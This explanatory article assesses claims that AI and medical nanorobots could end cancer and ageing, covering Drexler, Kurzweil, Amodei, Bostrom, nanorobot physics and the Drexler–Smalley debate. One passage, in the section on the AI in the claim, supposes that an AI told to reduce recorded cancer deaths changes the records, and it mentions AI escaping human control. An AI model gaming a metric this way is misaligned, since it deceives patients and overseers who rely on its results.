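# AI, nanorobots and the cure of cancer and ageing: plausibility, benefits and the risk of losing control

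## What is claimed for AI, nanorobots and long life

A medical nanorobot is a proposed machine, about as large as a bacterium, that would move through the body and repair or destroy single cells. In the 1980s, engineers began to describe such machines as a way to cure disease and halt ageing. Nobody has built one of the kind they described. More recently, some AI developers, futurists and philosophers have said that artificial intelligence could end ageing and most cancer, perhaps within a decade or two.

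These people differ on the method, the date and how sure they are. Some expect nanorobots to cure cancer and ageing, others have in mind drugs, gene editing and cell therapy, and others leave the method open. Even some of the hopeful ones warn that an AI able to do all this might escape human control.

### Machines that repair cells

The oldest version of the claim comes from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In May 1985 he said at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe that a coming technology could let people live indefinitely in perfect health. The talk was later printed as *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (1985). His *Engines of Creation* (1986) took the idea to a wide audience. Drexler starts from the idea that a tumour and healthy tissue contain the same kinds of atoms in different arrangements. Existing technology moves atoms trillions at a time, but a technology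 that handled atoms and molecules one by one could, in principle, correct a diseased arrangement.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, pointed out that a surgeon can cut out a cancer but cannot see or repair a cell, and may leave cancer cells behind. Its *Cell Repair Machines III* (1988) claimed that with machines working at the scale of molecules, no organic condition would be untreatable.

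The sizes are hard to picture, so the table also gives them enlarged two million times. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre.

| Object | Typical width | Enlarged two million times |
|---|---|---|
| Protein molecule | 5 nanometres | 1 centimetre, a marble |
| Virus | 100 nanometres | 20 centimetres, a football |
| Bacterium | 2,000 nanometres | 4 metres, a car |
| Human cell | 15,000 nanometres | 30 metres, a ten-storey building |

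If a nanorobot were the size of a car, it would have to repair something the size of a ten-storey building from the inside, and its smallest working parts would be the size of marbles. Scientific American's *Molecular Machines* described such parts, gears no bigger than a protein.

Drexler's main evidence that such machines are possible is that cells already contain them. The ribosome, a cluster of proteins and RNA, builds proteins by following coded instructions. Bacteria swim with a reversible rotary motor. The T4 phage, a virus, sticks to a bacterium, punches a hole in it and injects DNA. In *Cell Repair Machines II* (1985) he extended the argument to repair. A cell's internal compartments move about, so machinery can travel inside a cell. Biologists push needles into cells and operate on chromosomes, and some of the cells survive, so tools can get in without doing lasting damage. He thought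 the only other things repair requires are the ability to recognise molecules, take them apart and put them back together, and a computer to direct the work.

Each of those observations shows that one step is physically possible, but together they don't show how to fit a computer, a power supply and tools into something smaller than a cell, or how the computer would distinguish damage from normal variation. Later designers, above all Robert Freitas, tried to solve these problems on paper. His work includes a 2007 proposal for nanorobots that would replace a cell's chromosomes.

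### Kurzweil's timetable

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expected intelligent nanorobots in the body and brain to bring "vastly extended longevity". His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes these machines in more detail. In the passage that Znews published in Vietnamese, each nanorobot is about the size of a cell, has parts made of diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like carbon material, and carries sensors, manipulating arms, processors and transmitters. One for every hundred cells would come to several hundred billion per person, though Kurzweil acknowledges that nobody knows the right ratio and that far fewer might be enough. The nanorobots would monitor the blood, adjust its hormones, nutrients and oxygen, maintain organs and eventually replace them.

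His best-known date, about 2032, is his forecast for longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year of remaining life for each year that passes. If progress adds five months for every year lived, a person still loses seven months of remaining life each year. If it adds twelve, the loss stops. Accidents and infections would still kill people after that point.

In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*, an extract from the sequel, Kurzweil (2024) predicts that in the 2020s AI will find new drugs that keep many people alive for longer but do not cure ageing. He expects the "most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity around 2030, medical nanorobots to arrive during the 2030s, and people to have largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade. In a 2025 lecture reported in MIT News'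 *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he gave the date for escape velocity as "roughly 2032". He repeated that date in a 2026 interview quoted in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032*, and tied it to computers that would generate millions of candidate treatments and test them on simulated humans by 2030.

So the 2032 date depends entirely on drug discovery and simulated trials, while the larger claim, that ageing will be overcome by 2040, depends on nanorobots. For anyone to keep benefiting after 2032, progress must also continue to add more than a year of life expectancy each year, and Kurzweil proposes nanorobots as the means of doing this in the later 2030s.

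Two of Kurzweil's earlier forecasts have not come true. In 2006 he wrote in *Scientific American* that within 15 years, by 2021, medicine would be adding more than a year annually to remaining life expectancy. A critical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), cites his 2009 forecast that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. These misses do not refute his forecast for 2032, but they are a reason to give little weight to his confidence in it. The Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo rightly notes that 2032 is Kurzweil's personal forecast, not a scientific consensus, and that no proven method yet exists for extending human life substantially.

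### Three devices with one name

In the MIT lecture, Kurzweil spoke of "robots the size of molecules" that would enter the brain through the capillaries, but in his book the robots are the size of cells. In the enlarged model, a molecule is the size of a marble and a cell is the size of a block of flats. A machine with arms and a processor will not fit into the space of a molecule. People also use the word "nanorobot" for at least three different things.

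Drexler's followers and Kurzweil imagine diamondoid machines, which are rigid devices with gears, arms and an onboard computer. They exist only as calculations and drawings.

Devices made of DNA or protein exist in laboratories. A typical one is a folded DNA container that carries a drug and opens when it meets a particular molecule on a cell's surface. It senses the molecule and releases the drug through its shape and chemistry, without an engine or computer. Drexler saw this kind of work as a first stage, because he expected engineers to start with protein and use it to build more capable machines.

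Magnetically steered microrobots also exist, and most are much bigger, from about a thousandth of a millimetre to a millimetre across. A magnet outside the body pulls or spins them, and a person or computer makes the decisions. They can carry a drug to a particular place in the body, but they do not repair molecules inside a cell.

The "nanorobots" that headlines describe as shrinking tumours in mice are almost always DNA devices or steered particles. Such results may matter a good deal for cancer treatment, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone can build Kurzweil's machines.

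### Claims that do without nanorobots

Kurzweil believes that AI's full promise requires microscopic robots in our veins. Nathaniel Rich, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for the *New York Times*, called this a central conviction of AI's boosters, but two of the most prominent people to connect AI with long life do not share it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which shares its title with the critical chapter on Kurzweil, that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought it could be one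 to two years away, or considerably more.

He expects the speed because, in his view, a handful of discoveries drive most of biology and more talent would produce them faster. His examples of what might come are:

- better software of the AlphaFold type (AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins)
- more selective gene editing
- more advanced cell therapies
- better implants, through new materials and miniaturisation
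- control over stem cells, so that tissue regrows
- an immune system that doctors can turn on against cancer and off in autoimmune disease

Amodei's forecast does not include nanorobots, and the implants are the closest thing to them. The forecast does not depend on whether diamondoid machines can work.

Amodei makes a bolder claim about ageing, with less support. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues such claims, quotes his remark that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend". Much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths in childhood and from infections, which is different from slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this in a footnote but says he is still relying on the trend. He also notes that if researchers did double the human lifespan within the decade, they might not know by then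 that they had. He says his whole list of medical advances lacks any rigorous method and is likely to prove wrong in its details.

The other is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and led it until it closed in 2024. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that a sufficiently advanced AI could devise cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. He cites Freitas in a footnote, next to Amodei and an earlier book of his own, but his argument requires only that ageing stops, whether or not nanorobots are the means. If people kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Bostrom uses that figure to ask how much danger from AI people alive today should accept.

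In November 2026 Bostrom repeated the estimate on a podcast, *The a16z Show*, as a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years, calling it perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* pointed out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live so long, though Bostrom did not present the estimate as such evidence. VTC News' *AI siêu trí tuệ có thể giúp con người sống tới 1.400* correctly described the 1,400-year figure as a hypothetical calculation, and noted that it is more than eleven times the longest human life on record, the 122 years of Jeanne Calment. "Conservative" applies to the arithmetic, which assumes that ageing has stopped, and the number is not evidence about whether ageing can be stopped.

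### The AI in the claim

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom deliberately defines the term loosely because his argument does not depend on an exact threshold. Amodei's "country of geniuses", each more capable than any Nobel laureate, comes close to this definition.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. An AI has a misspecified goal when the objective people gave it, or the one it learned in training, differs from what they wanted. For example, an AI told to reduce recorded cancer deaths could succeed by changing what doctors record. In a weak system this is a nuisance that people can fix, but the worry is about a system too capable for anyone to fix. In a 2024 interview with Perfil, Bostrom described the outcome as a future shaped by the AI's goals, and he treated people's deliberate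 misuse of AI as a separate danger.

### Five links

The full claim is that AI will soon produce nanorobots that end cancer and ageing, and that this will go well for us. Five things must be true for the claim to hold.

1. The device could work. A machine that small could power itself, find its target and act on it inside a living body.
2. Someone could build it, in the billions that treatment would take.
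3. It would cure the disease. A robot that kills every tumour cell it recognises is no cure if some cells escape recognition, and repairing one kind of damage may not stop ageing.
4. AI would get there quickly, within years or a few decades.
5. The AI would stay under human control.

Drexler's early argument is mostly about whether the machines could work and whether anyone could build them. Amodei's forecast is about speed. Bostrom assumes the medical advances can be achieved, by whatever method, and asks how much risk of losing control is worth accepting for them. Kurzweil's case depends on all five points, and he told his MIT audience that "we are not doomed to fail" at controlling the risks.

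A cure without nanorobots avoids the hard versions of the first two links. A drug or an engineered immune cell must still work in the body and be manufactured, but companies already make both and doctors already prescribe them. Each extra link adds a way to fail. If, for illustration, each link had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold about 33% of the time, and the last three alone about 51%.

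In practice, the links would affect one another. An AI good enough to speed up medicine might also help to design the machines, which would make them easier to build, but such an AI would be harder to control. A cure from narrow tools such as AlphaFold, with human scientists in charge, would avoid most of the control problem but would probably take longer than Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

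## What a robot inside the body would have to do

Even if a factory could build any stable arrangement of atoms, a nanorobot would still have to travel through the body, run on whatever fuel it found there, recognise a cell and do its job without harming the patient. These problems depend on conditions inside the body, so engineers can analyse many of them on paper before anyone builds a robot.

A robot that travels in the blood must be small enough to pass through the capillaries, the narrowest vessels. *Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2002) gives their average width as 8 micrometres (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), though they can be as narrow as 4. Red blood cells are nearly 8 micrometres wide and fold to get through. A diamondoid machine cannot fold, so Freitas expects blood-borne nanorobots to typically measure no more than 2 or 3 micrometres, though one of his designs is slightly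 longer.

### Moving

A boat coasts when its engine stops because its momentum carries it on against the drag of the water. The Reynolds number compares these two effects. It equals ρvL/η, where ρ is the fluid's density, v the object's speed, L its size and η the fluid's viscosity, or thickness. It is around a million for a human swimmer and about 0.00001 for a machine one micrometre across moving through water at 10 micrometres a second. If the machine's motor stops, it loses its speed in less than a millionth of a second and drifts less than a hundredth of the width of an atom.

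In the 1970s the American physicist Edward Purcell explained what this means for swimming, in a result now known as the scallop theorem. A scallop opens its shell slowly and snaps it shut, and the fast stroke pushes it further than the slow one pulls it back. When viscosity dominates, speed makes no difference and only the sequence of shapes matters. Closing the shell repeats the shapes of opening it in reverse order, so a microscopic scallop, or any machine with a single hinge, would move forward a little and then return exactly to where it started. Bacteria avoid the problem by turning a corkscrew-shaped tail, and a robot could do the same.

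Swimming takes very little energy. Pushing a one-micrometre sphere at 10 micrometres a second takes about a millionth of a picowatt (a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt). Even a propeller that wasted 99% of its energy would need only a ten-thousandth of a picowatt, far less than the robot's other systems would use.

In most designs, the blood carries the robot. Tad Hogg and Freitas calculated how such robots might run on blood sugar in *Chemical Power for Microscopic Robots in Capillaries* (2009). They point out that a robot drifting with the blood comes within a few cell diameters of most cells in the body. It would have to propel itself only over the last stretch, through the capillary wall and between the cells, as immune cells do.

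The robot would also have to cope with Brownian motion, the random jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. A sphere's diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly this jostling moves it from its starting point, is D = kT/(6πηa), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, η the fluid's viscosity and a the sphere's radius. For a sphere one micrometre across in plasma at body temperature, with a viscosity 1.2 times that of water, D is about 0.38 square micrometres a second. After a time t, the sphere is typically √(6Dt) from where it started. After one second that is about 1.5 micrometres, more than the sphere's width.

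This distance grows only with the square root of time. Brownian motion moves the sphere about 5 micrometres in ten seconds, while a steady swimmer would cover 100. A motor can move the machine faster than Brownian motion does, but steering is harder because the same collisions also turn the machine. At this size it loses its heading in about half a second, so it must correct its course several times a second to follow a planned route. It must also hold on to a cell while operating on it.

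### Finding the right cell

A circuit of the bloodstream takes about a minute. According to *Chemical Power for Swarms of Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels* (Hogg, 2023), a robot passes through an average of 1.25 capillaries on each circuit, out of about 20 billion. A single robot drifting at random would therefore visit a particular capillary about once in 30,000 years. With ten billion robots, one would pass through it every minute and a half, and with a trillion, about once a second. This is why the proposals call for such large numbers of robots.

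A robot that reaches the right place must then recognise its target cell. Freitas's designs use a small rotor with pockets shaped to fit one kind of molecule, and a probe that registers whether each pocket is full, so that the robot can count molecules. Molecules arrive at random, so a count of 100 is uncertain by about 10, and a more reliable count takes longer. At normal capillary speeds the robot drifts past a cell in less than a tenth of a second. It must identify the cell in that time, attach itself to it, or combine its readings with those of other robots. All of these are physically possible, but a diseased cell may not carry a molecule that healthy cells lack.

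### A mechanical red blood cell

Freitas worked out his best-known design, the respirocyte, in unusual detail in 1995 and 1996. It would do a simple job, carrying oxygen and carbon dioxide as a red blood cell does.

The respirocyte is a diamondoid sphere one micrometre across, built from 18 billion atoms. One tank holds up to about 1.5 billion oxygen molecules, another holds up to the same number of carbon dioxide molecules, and a third holds water as ballast. The gas is at 1,000 atmospheres, far below the roughly 100,000 atmospheres that Freitas gives as a cautious working limit for flawless diamond.

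He considered a plain tank that leaked oxygen but rejected it, because a dose of one cubic centimetre would run out in two minutes and supplying oxygen without removing carbon dioxide would make the blood dangerously acidic. The respirocyte therefore has rotors that pump oxygen in at the lungs and out in the tissues, and carbon dioxide the other way. Each rotor measures about 14 nanometres at its widest and moves a million molecules a second. Each of the twelve pumping stations around the sphere has its own power plant, which burns glucose from the blood with oxygen from the tank. One plant produces 0.3 picowatts, enough to fill the oxygen tank in ten seconds and to run the whole device if the others fail.

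A dose that matched the oxygen delivery of all the patient's red cells would contain 5.36 trillion respirocytes. Mixed with an equal volume of water, it would fill 5.6 cubic centimetres, about a teaspoon. Freitas says it would supply oxygen for nearly two minutes to a patient who had stopped breathing. His largest dose, 954 trillion devices in a litre of fluid, would let a resting person hold their breath for 3.8 hours. In proportion to the number of devices, the smaller dose would then last only about 77 seconds, so one of his two estimates must be off.

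His safety analysis mostly considers one device at a time. If all twelve of a respirocyte's power plants jammed on, it would give off 7.3 picowatts, and the surrounding blood would absorb the heat without warming noticeably. But the devices are identical and respond to the same broadcast commands, so one faulty command could affect them all. If it jammed every power plant on, the standard dose would give off about 39 watts, more than a third of the heat a resting body produces.

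### Power and heat

The respirocyte needs very little power. A robot that moves, senses and operates on cells would need much more, and for long jobs the obvious fuel is glucose. Burning one glucose molecule takes six oxygen molecules, and plasma contains roughly a hundred times more glucose than oxygen, so the oxygen supply would limit the robot's power.

A sphere of radius a that absorbs every oxygen molecule reaching it collects them at a rate of 4πDac, where D now describes how fast oxygen spreads through plasma and c is its concentration. A robot twice as wide therefore gets twice the oxygen but has eight times the volume. Robots close together also compete for oxygen. Hogg and Freitas modelled robots about one micrometre across, attached in rings to a capillary wall. With the surrounding tissue at rest, each robot in a single ring of 20 could generate 69 picowatts, but each of 200 robots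 in ten adjoining rings could generate only 17.

Hogg later modelled the whole circulation, with robots 2 micrometres across that drift with the blood and absorb as much oxygen as they can. The volumes in the table follow from that diameter. For comparison, a resting body produces about 100 watts of heat.

| Robots in the blood | Total volume | Average usable power per robot | Total heat |
|---|---|---|---|
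| 10 billion | 0.04 millilitres | 460 picowatts | 9 watts |
| 100 billion | 0.4 millilitres | 325 picowatts | 65 watts |
| 1 trillion | 4 millilitres | 120 picowatts | 240 watts |

A trillion robots at full power would use up the oxygen in the blood before it returned to the lungs. Most tissue at rest would still get enough, because blood delivers oxygen in the capillaries before it enters the veins, but the cells lining the veins might not. *Chemical Power Variability among Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels* (Hogg, 2024) found that oxygen would fall lowest mainly in medium-sized veins near the end of the longest routes through the body. In an anaemic patient, a trillion robots would take all the oxygen before the blood reached the capillaries.

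Kurzweil's figure of several hundred billion robots per person lies between the last two rows of the table. If each robot were 2 micrometres across, 300 billion of them would fill about 1.3 millilitres, a quarter of a teaspoon. If each used 100 picowatts and had fuel cells that turned half the fuel's energy into useful power, as in Hogg's model, together they would produce 60 watts of heat. The patient's body would have to take in extra oxygen and shed the extra heat for as long as the robots ran, as it does during light activity. At 10 picowatts each, the heat would be only 6 watts.

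His claim that each robot is about the size of a cell is more problematic than the number of robots. If each were 15 micrometres across, a typical width for a human cell, 300 billion of them would fill half a litre, and none would fit through a capillary. The number is physically plausible only if the robots are the size of bacteria and use little power.

Robots could carry their own oxygen in tanks, but this would work poorly. Hogg calculated that a tank holding enough oxygen to supply 100 picowatts for one circuit of the bloodstream would fill a third of the robot. It would also take ten seconds to load in the lungs, while blood passes through a lung capillary in about three-quarters of a second.

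### Computing and communicating

Freitas's respirocyte design includes a mechanical computer to read sensors, open valves and carry out commands. It handles 10,000 bits a second, about as much as an IBM machine of 1960. Hogg uses an estimate of 0.1 picowatts for this kind of computing. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature 0.1 picowatts would be enough for about 30 million erasures a second. The respirocyte's computer is well within that limit, but a robot that had to distinguish a damaged molecule from a harmless variant would need a far more complicated program.

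Freitas proposes using ultrasound to command the robot from outside the body. A doctor would send coded pressure pulses through the patient's tissue, and parts in the robot's surface, each 20 to 30 nanometres across, would turn the pulses into movements that the robot's computer could read.

Sending messages back is harder. Hogg and Freitas think that robots could signal to one another over about 100 micrometres, using sound waves tens of micrometres long. But a source can aim a sound beam only if it is at least about as large as the wavelength, so robots would have to act as a group to aim one. Hogg expects that robots might have to wait until the blood carried them near the skin before they could send a message out of the body. A doctor could therefore stop the robots quickly but might learn only later what they had done.

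### Acting on a cell

*Microbivores* (Freitas, 2005) describes an artificial white blood cell that destroys microbes in the bloodstream. The robot, called a microbivore, is a flattened spheroid 3.4 micrometres long and 2 micrometres thick, made of 610 billion atoms. A bacterium that bumps into it sticks to binding sites on the hull. Small extending arms pass the bacterium to an opening at the front, where blades mince it. According to the Foresight Institute, a sequence of 40 enzymes, pumped in and out six times, then breaks the remains down into simple molecules such as amino acids and sugars, which the robot releases into the blood. The cycle takes 30 seconds and handles 2 cubic micrometres of material, more than the volume of most bacteria that cause blood infections.

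Each microbivore may use up to 200 picowatts, so a dose of 100 billion would use up to 20 watts, which is consistent with Hogg's figures for robots spread through the circulation. Microbivores crowded on a capillary wall could not run at full power, because each might get only 17 picowatts. Freitas calls his paper a scaling study, in which he checked whether the parts would fit and have enough power and time, and says it is not a complete design.

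Freitas's proposed chromallocyte is a robot that would replace a cell's chromosomes. In *Nanotechnology and Radically Extended Life Span*, he describes a machine outside the body that would build a corrected set from the patient's own genome. Each robot would carry one set to one cell, enter the nucleus, remove the old chromosomes, put in the new ones and leave. He expects this to cure inherited diseases, return cancer cells to a healthy state and undo the genetic damage of ageing.

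The DNA a chromallocyte has to carry would not fit in a small robot. The DNA of a human cell, packed with no gaps, takes up about 7 cubic micrometres, while a sphere 2 micrometres across has a volume of only 4. A chromallocyte must therefore be larger than the robots in Hogg's calculations and still squeeze through the capillaries. It must also preserve the cell's pattern of chemical marks, which control which genes are active. A liver cell and a nerve cell have the same genes but different marks, so correct DNA with the wrong marks could leave a cell alive but unable to do its job.

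### Getting out again

Freitas would remove respirocytes by passing the patient's blood through a centrifuge. An ultrasound signal would make each device adjust its ballast until it neither sank nor floated. The blood cells would move outwards, the respirocytes would stay in the plasma, and a filter would catch them.

This works only for devices that can still respond. Freitas expects radiation damage to disable an average respirocyte after about 20 years. If a standard dose stayed in the body and failures were spread evenly over time, about 700 million devices would fail every day. The body already digests far more red blood cells than that each day, but it has no way to digest the devices' diamond.

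Freitas proposes that microbivores leave the body through the kidneys, in the urine. A healthy kidney keeps particles larger than about 10 nanometres out of the urine, and a microbivore is hundreds of times larger, so it would have to propel itself through the kidney's filter without tearing it. Freitas's publication list, *Nanomedicine, Nanorobotics, Nanofactories, Molecular Assemblers and Machine-Phase Nanotechnology Publications*, lists a paper on steering robots through the kidney as "in preparation".

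### Jones's objections

The British physicist Richard Jones made the best-known case against diamondoid machines in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. He argued that Drexler's followers had applied the engineering of large machines to the molecular scale, where different forces dominate. Viscosity would hold a tiny submarine back, Brownian motion would shake its parts out of alignment, and strong surface forces would probably make it stick to the first thing it touched. Cells cope because evolution has adapted their soft materials to these conditions. Proteins work by changing shape, and cells use Brownian motion to move molecules.

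There is little dispute about viscosity, and Hogg and Freitas list both it and Brownian motion among the main difficulties. The usual solution proposed for shaking parts is to make them stiff. At body temperature, a part held by a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres, a fraction of the width of an atom. If the spring is a hundred times softer, the part shakes by 0.2 nanometres. Stiff diamondoid parts could therefore stay aligned if they were short and thick. But a rod ten times as long bends a thousand times more easily and shakes about thirty times as far, so stiff materials are a weaker solution for the long arms that a repair robot would need.

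Designers can also keep the internal gears from sticking by sealing them off from water and giving them surfaces that do not bond to one another. They cannot seal the outside, because the robot's sensors and pumps must touch the blood. Proteins in plasma settle on almost any foreign surface within minutes. This coating could block the pockets that bind specific molecules and mark the robot for removal by immune cells in the liver and spleen.

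Freitas had addressed this objection before it was raised. He wrote that early tests had shown diamondoid surfaces to be very compatible with the body, though he admitted that definitive data were lacking. A surface can avoid causing inflammation and still collect proteins, so this answers only part of the objection. Freitas and the engineer Ralph Merkle also responded directly to a later article by Jones in 2008. They republished their response under a title about the research challenges of building diamondoid structures, which is a different problem from keeping them clean in blood.

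Better evidence comes from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Freitas reports that the spleen quickly removes injected phages from the blood even without an immune response. Researchers led by Merril passed phages repeatedly through mice and kept the ones that lasted. After 24 hours, the selected phages were at least 13,000 times better at avoiding capture than the originals, because one amino acid on their surface had changed. The right surface can therefore greatly improve a particle's ability to avoid capture, but the researchers found it by trial in living animals, and nobody could have predicted it from a design. A robot is also much larger than a phage, and too stiff to squeeze through the spleen's narrow slits as red cells do.

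Jones does not think diamondoid machines break any physical law, but he judges them the least likely of the available routes to succeed. The calculations fit that judgement. They rule out a cell-sized rigid robot in a capillary and a trillion robots running at full power for long periods, but not a few hundred billion bacteria-sized robots with a modest power supply. Nobody has yet run a computer, a fuel cell and a set of sensors together in a machine that small, and in 2008 Freitas himself called medical nanorobots "just theory". Researchers could test clearance without a working robot by injecting plain diamond spheres of the right size into animals and measuring how long they stayed in the blood.

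## Whether molecular machines of this kind can be built

Freitas's respirocyte has 18 billion atoms, and nearly all of them would have to be in the right place. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid and letting them collide at random. This works well for small molecules, but the chemist can't choose where the next atom goes on a large block of diamond. In 1981 Drexler proposed holding reactive molecules and pushing them together at a chosen spot. Building a structure by mechanically placing reactive atoms or molecules in this way is called mechanosynthesis.

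Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest machines would join molecular fragments into parts, conveyors would carry the parts to larger machines, and those would assemble products big enough to hold. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing and Technology Policy* gives his estimates that aircraft structures would have about a fiftieth of their present mass and that computers would need about 100 atoms per device, compared with about 100 billion in the microchips of the time. The same factory would also make medical nanorobots.

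### Placing two carbon atoms

The best worked example of mechanosynthesis comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that has published papers co-written by Freitas and Merkle. The work involves placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, not building diamond.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the apparatus. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap, which shows where the atoms are. Nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the needle, so nobody can predict how it will react with the surface. CBN reversed the arrangement by scattering identical "tool" molecules over a silicon sample and holding a silicon chip with a flat tip above them. Each upright molecule acts as a needle and images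 the chip, which is where the building takes place.

The tool molecule is a rigid cage with three legs that attach to the sample. A germanium atom joins the top of the cage to two carbon atoms, which are capped by an iodine atom. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the molecule in a vacuum at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

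1. The operator finds an upright tool molecule and uses it to image the chip, which has a coat of hydrogen atoms.
2. Pulses of voltage knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond.
3. Away from that spot, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine cap comes off. The carbon pair is now highly reactive.
4. The operator lines the tool up with the bare silicon atoms, turns the voltage off and brings the two surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt.
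5. A carbon atom bonds to the chip. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
6. The operator moves to a fresh tool molecule and images the result.

Most chemical reactions need heat to get over an energy barrier, and there is almost no heat at this temperature. Barrera and colleagues calculated how a tool could remove a hydrogen atom without that heat. When the surfaces are far apart, the barrier is about 1.2 electronvolts, thousands of times the thermal energy available. As the surfaces approach, the barrier shrinks until it disappears and the hydrogen atom moves across.

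Predicting which bond will break is harder. The carbon pair stays on the chip only if its bond to germanium breaks before its bond to silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond, so if anything the silicon bond should break first. In the experiments, the germanium bond usually broke. Calculations of this kind are the main evidence for most of the reactions a diamondoid factory would use.

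### Billions of steps

If each operation adds two atoms, building a respirocyte takes 9 billion operations. If each operation fails with probability p, the chance of completing N operations without a failure is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) for small p. An even chance of building a perfect respirocyte would require a failure rate of about one in 13 billion.

A respirocyte could probably work with some atoms out of place, and a factory could also discard defective parts. If each part takes 1,000 operations and one operation in 10,000 fails, about 90% of the parts will be perfect. The factory can assemble the respirocyte from nine million of these if it can identify the defective ones. The accuracy it needs in each operation therefore depends heavily on how small a part it can test. But it would have to detect a single misplaced atom quickly and join the parts without adding many new errors.

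Speed is a separate problem. At one operation a second, building a respirocyte would take 285 years. Drexler expects a tool to perform a million operations a second, because a moving part a million times smaller can move back and forth about a million times as often. That would cut the time to two and a half hours. But Freitas's standard dose contains 5.36 trillion respirocytes, which a single tool would need 1.5 billion years to make. Making them in a day would take about 560 billion tools working at once.

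Nobody could build that many tools one at a time, so the first tools would have to build more tools. If the number doubled each round, one tool would become about 550 billion after 39 rounds. In the 1980s Drexler imagined small assemblers that copied themselves. He later preferred a factory with its machines fixed in place, which could make the parts for another factory. Ready-made molecules from ordinary chemistry could reduce the number of steps, but either design would still have to make almost all its own parts, including its computers and motors.

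### The argument between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of football-shaped carbon molecules, thought none of this would work. He set out two objections in Scientific American in September 2001.

Smalley's first objection was "fat fingers". An atom that is about to react has other atoms crowded around it, and Smalley thought an assembler would need to control all of them. That would take several manipulators, which would themselves be made of atoms and would not fit into the space. His second objection was "sticky fingers". An atom that bonded to a manipulator might not come off when the assembler had to release it.

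Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and the three that followed. Drexler said he had never proposed fingers that held individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes bring whole molecules together in the right position, and the bonds inside each molecule keep its other atoms in place. He argued that an assembler could do the same.

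Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that depended on them could not make anything that water would destroy. Living things make wood and bone, but not steel, titanium or silicon crystals. Smalley also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones. He asked Drexler to identify any kind of enzyme chemistry he had in mind that worked without water.

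Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and no water. He argued that holding the molecules in position would keep them away from anything they should not react with, and that chemical groups fixed near the reaction could do some of what water does in a cell. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the tool, the angle or the target. Smalley still expected pushing molecules together to produce the wrong reaction most of the time, because a robot arm controls only a few directions of motion while the reacting atoms can move in many. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was "very, very short".

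Drexler was right that the fingers were not part of his proposal. Smalley was broadly right about what cells can make, but his argument about water does not apply to a machine that works in a vacuum. His last objection is much stronger than his first two, because a factory needs a large set of reliable reactions, and in 2003 neither man knew from experiment how many existed. Drexler was relying on calculations and Smalley on a chemist's experience of reactions going wrong. They also left open how to get from a single reaction to a working factory.

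### The 2006 review

Drexler had called for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 a National Research Council committee advising the US government published one. *Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of the council's review of the national nanotechnology programme, begins with molecules that arrange themselves. The committee found this a feasible way to make materials and simple devices. It saw a problem with complicated devices, because errors add up as the number of parts grows and simple self-assembly cannot correct them.

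The committee then considered factories like Drexler's, which it said would need very few errors, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It acknowledged that theorists had argued all this was attainable, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such a factory, or say which line of research was most likely to lead to one. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. The Foresight Institute titled its summary of the report *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

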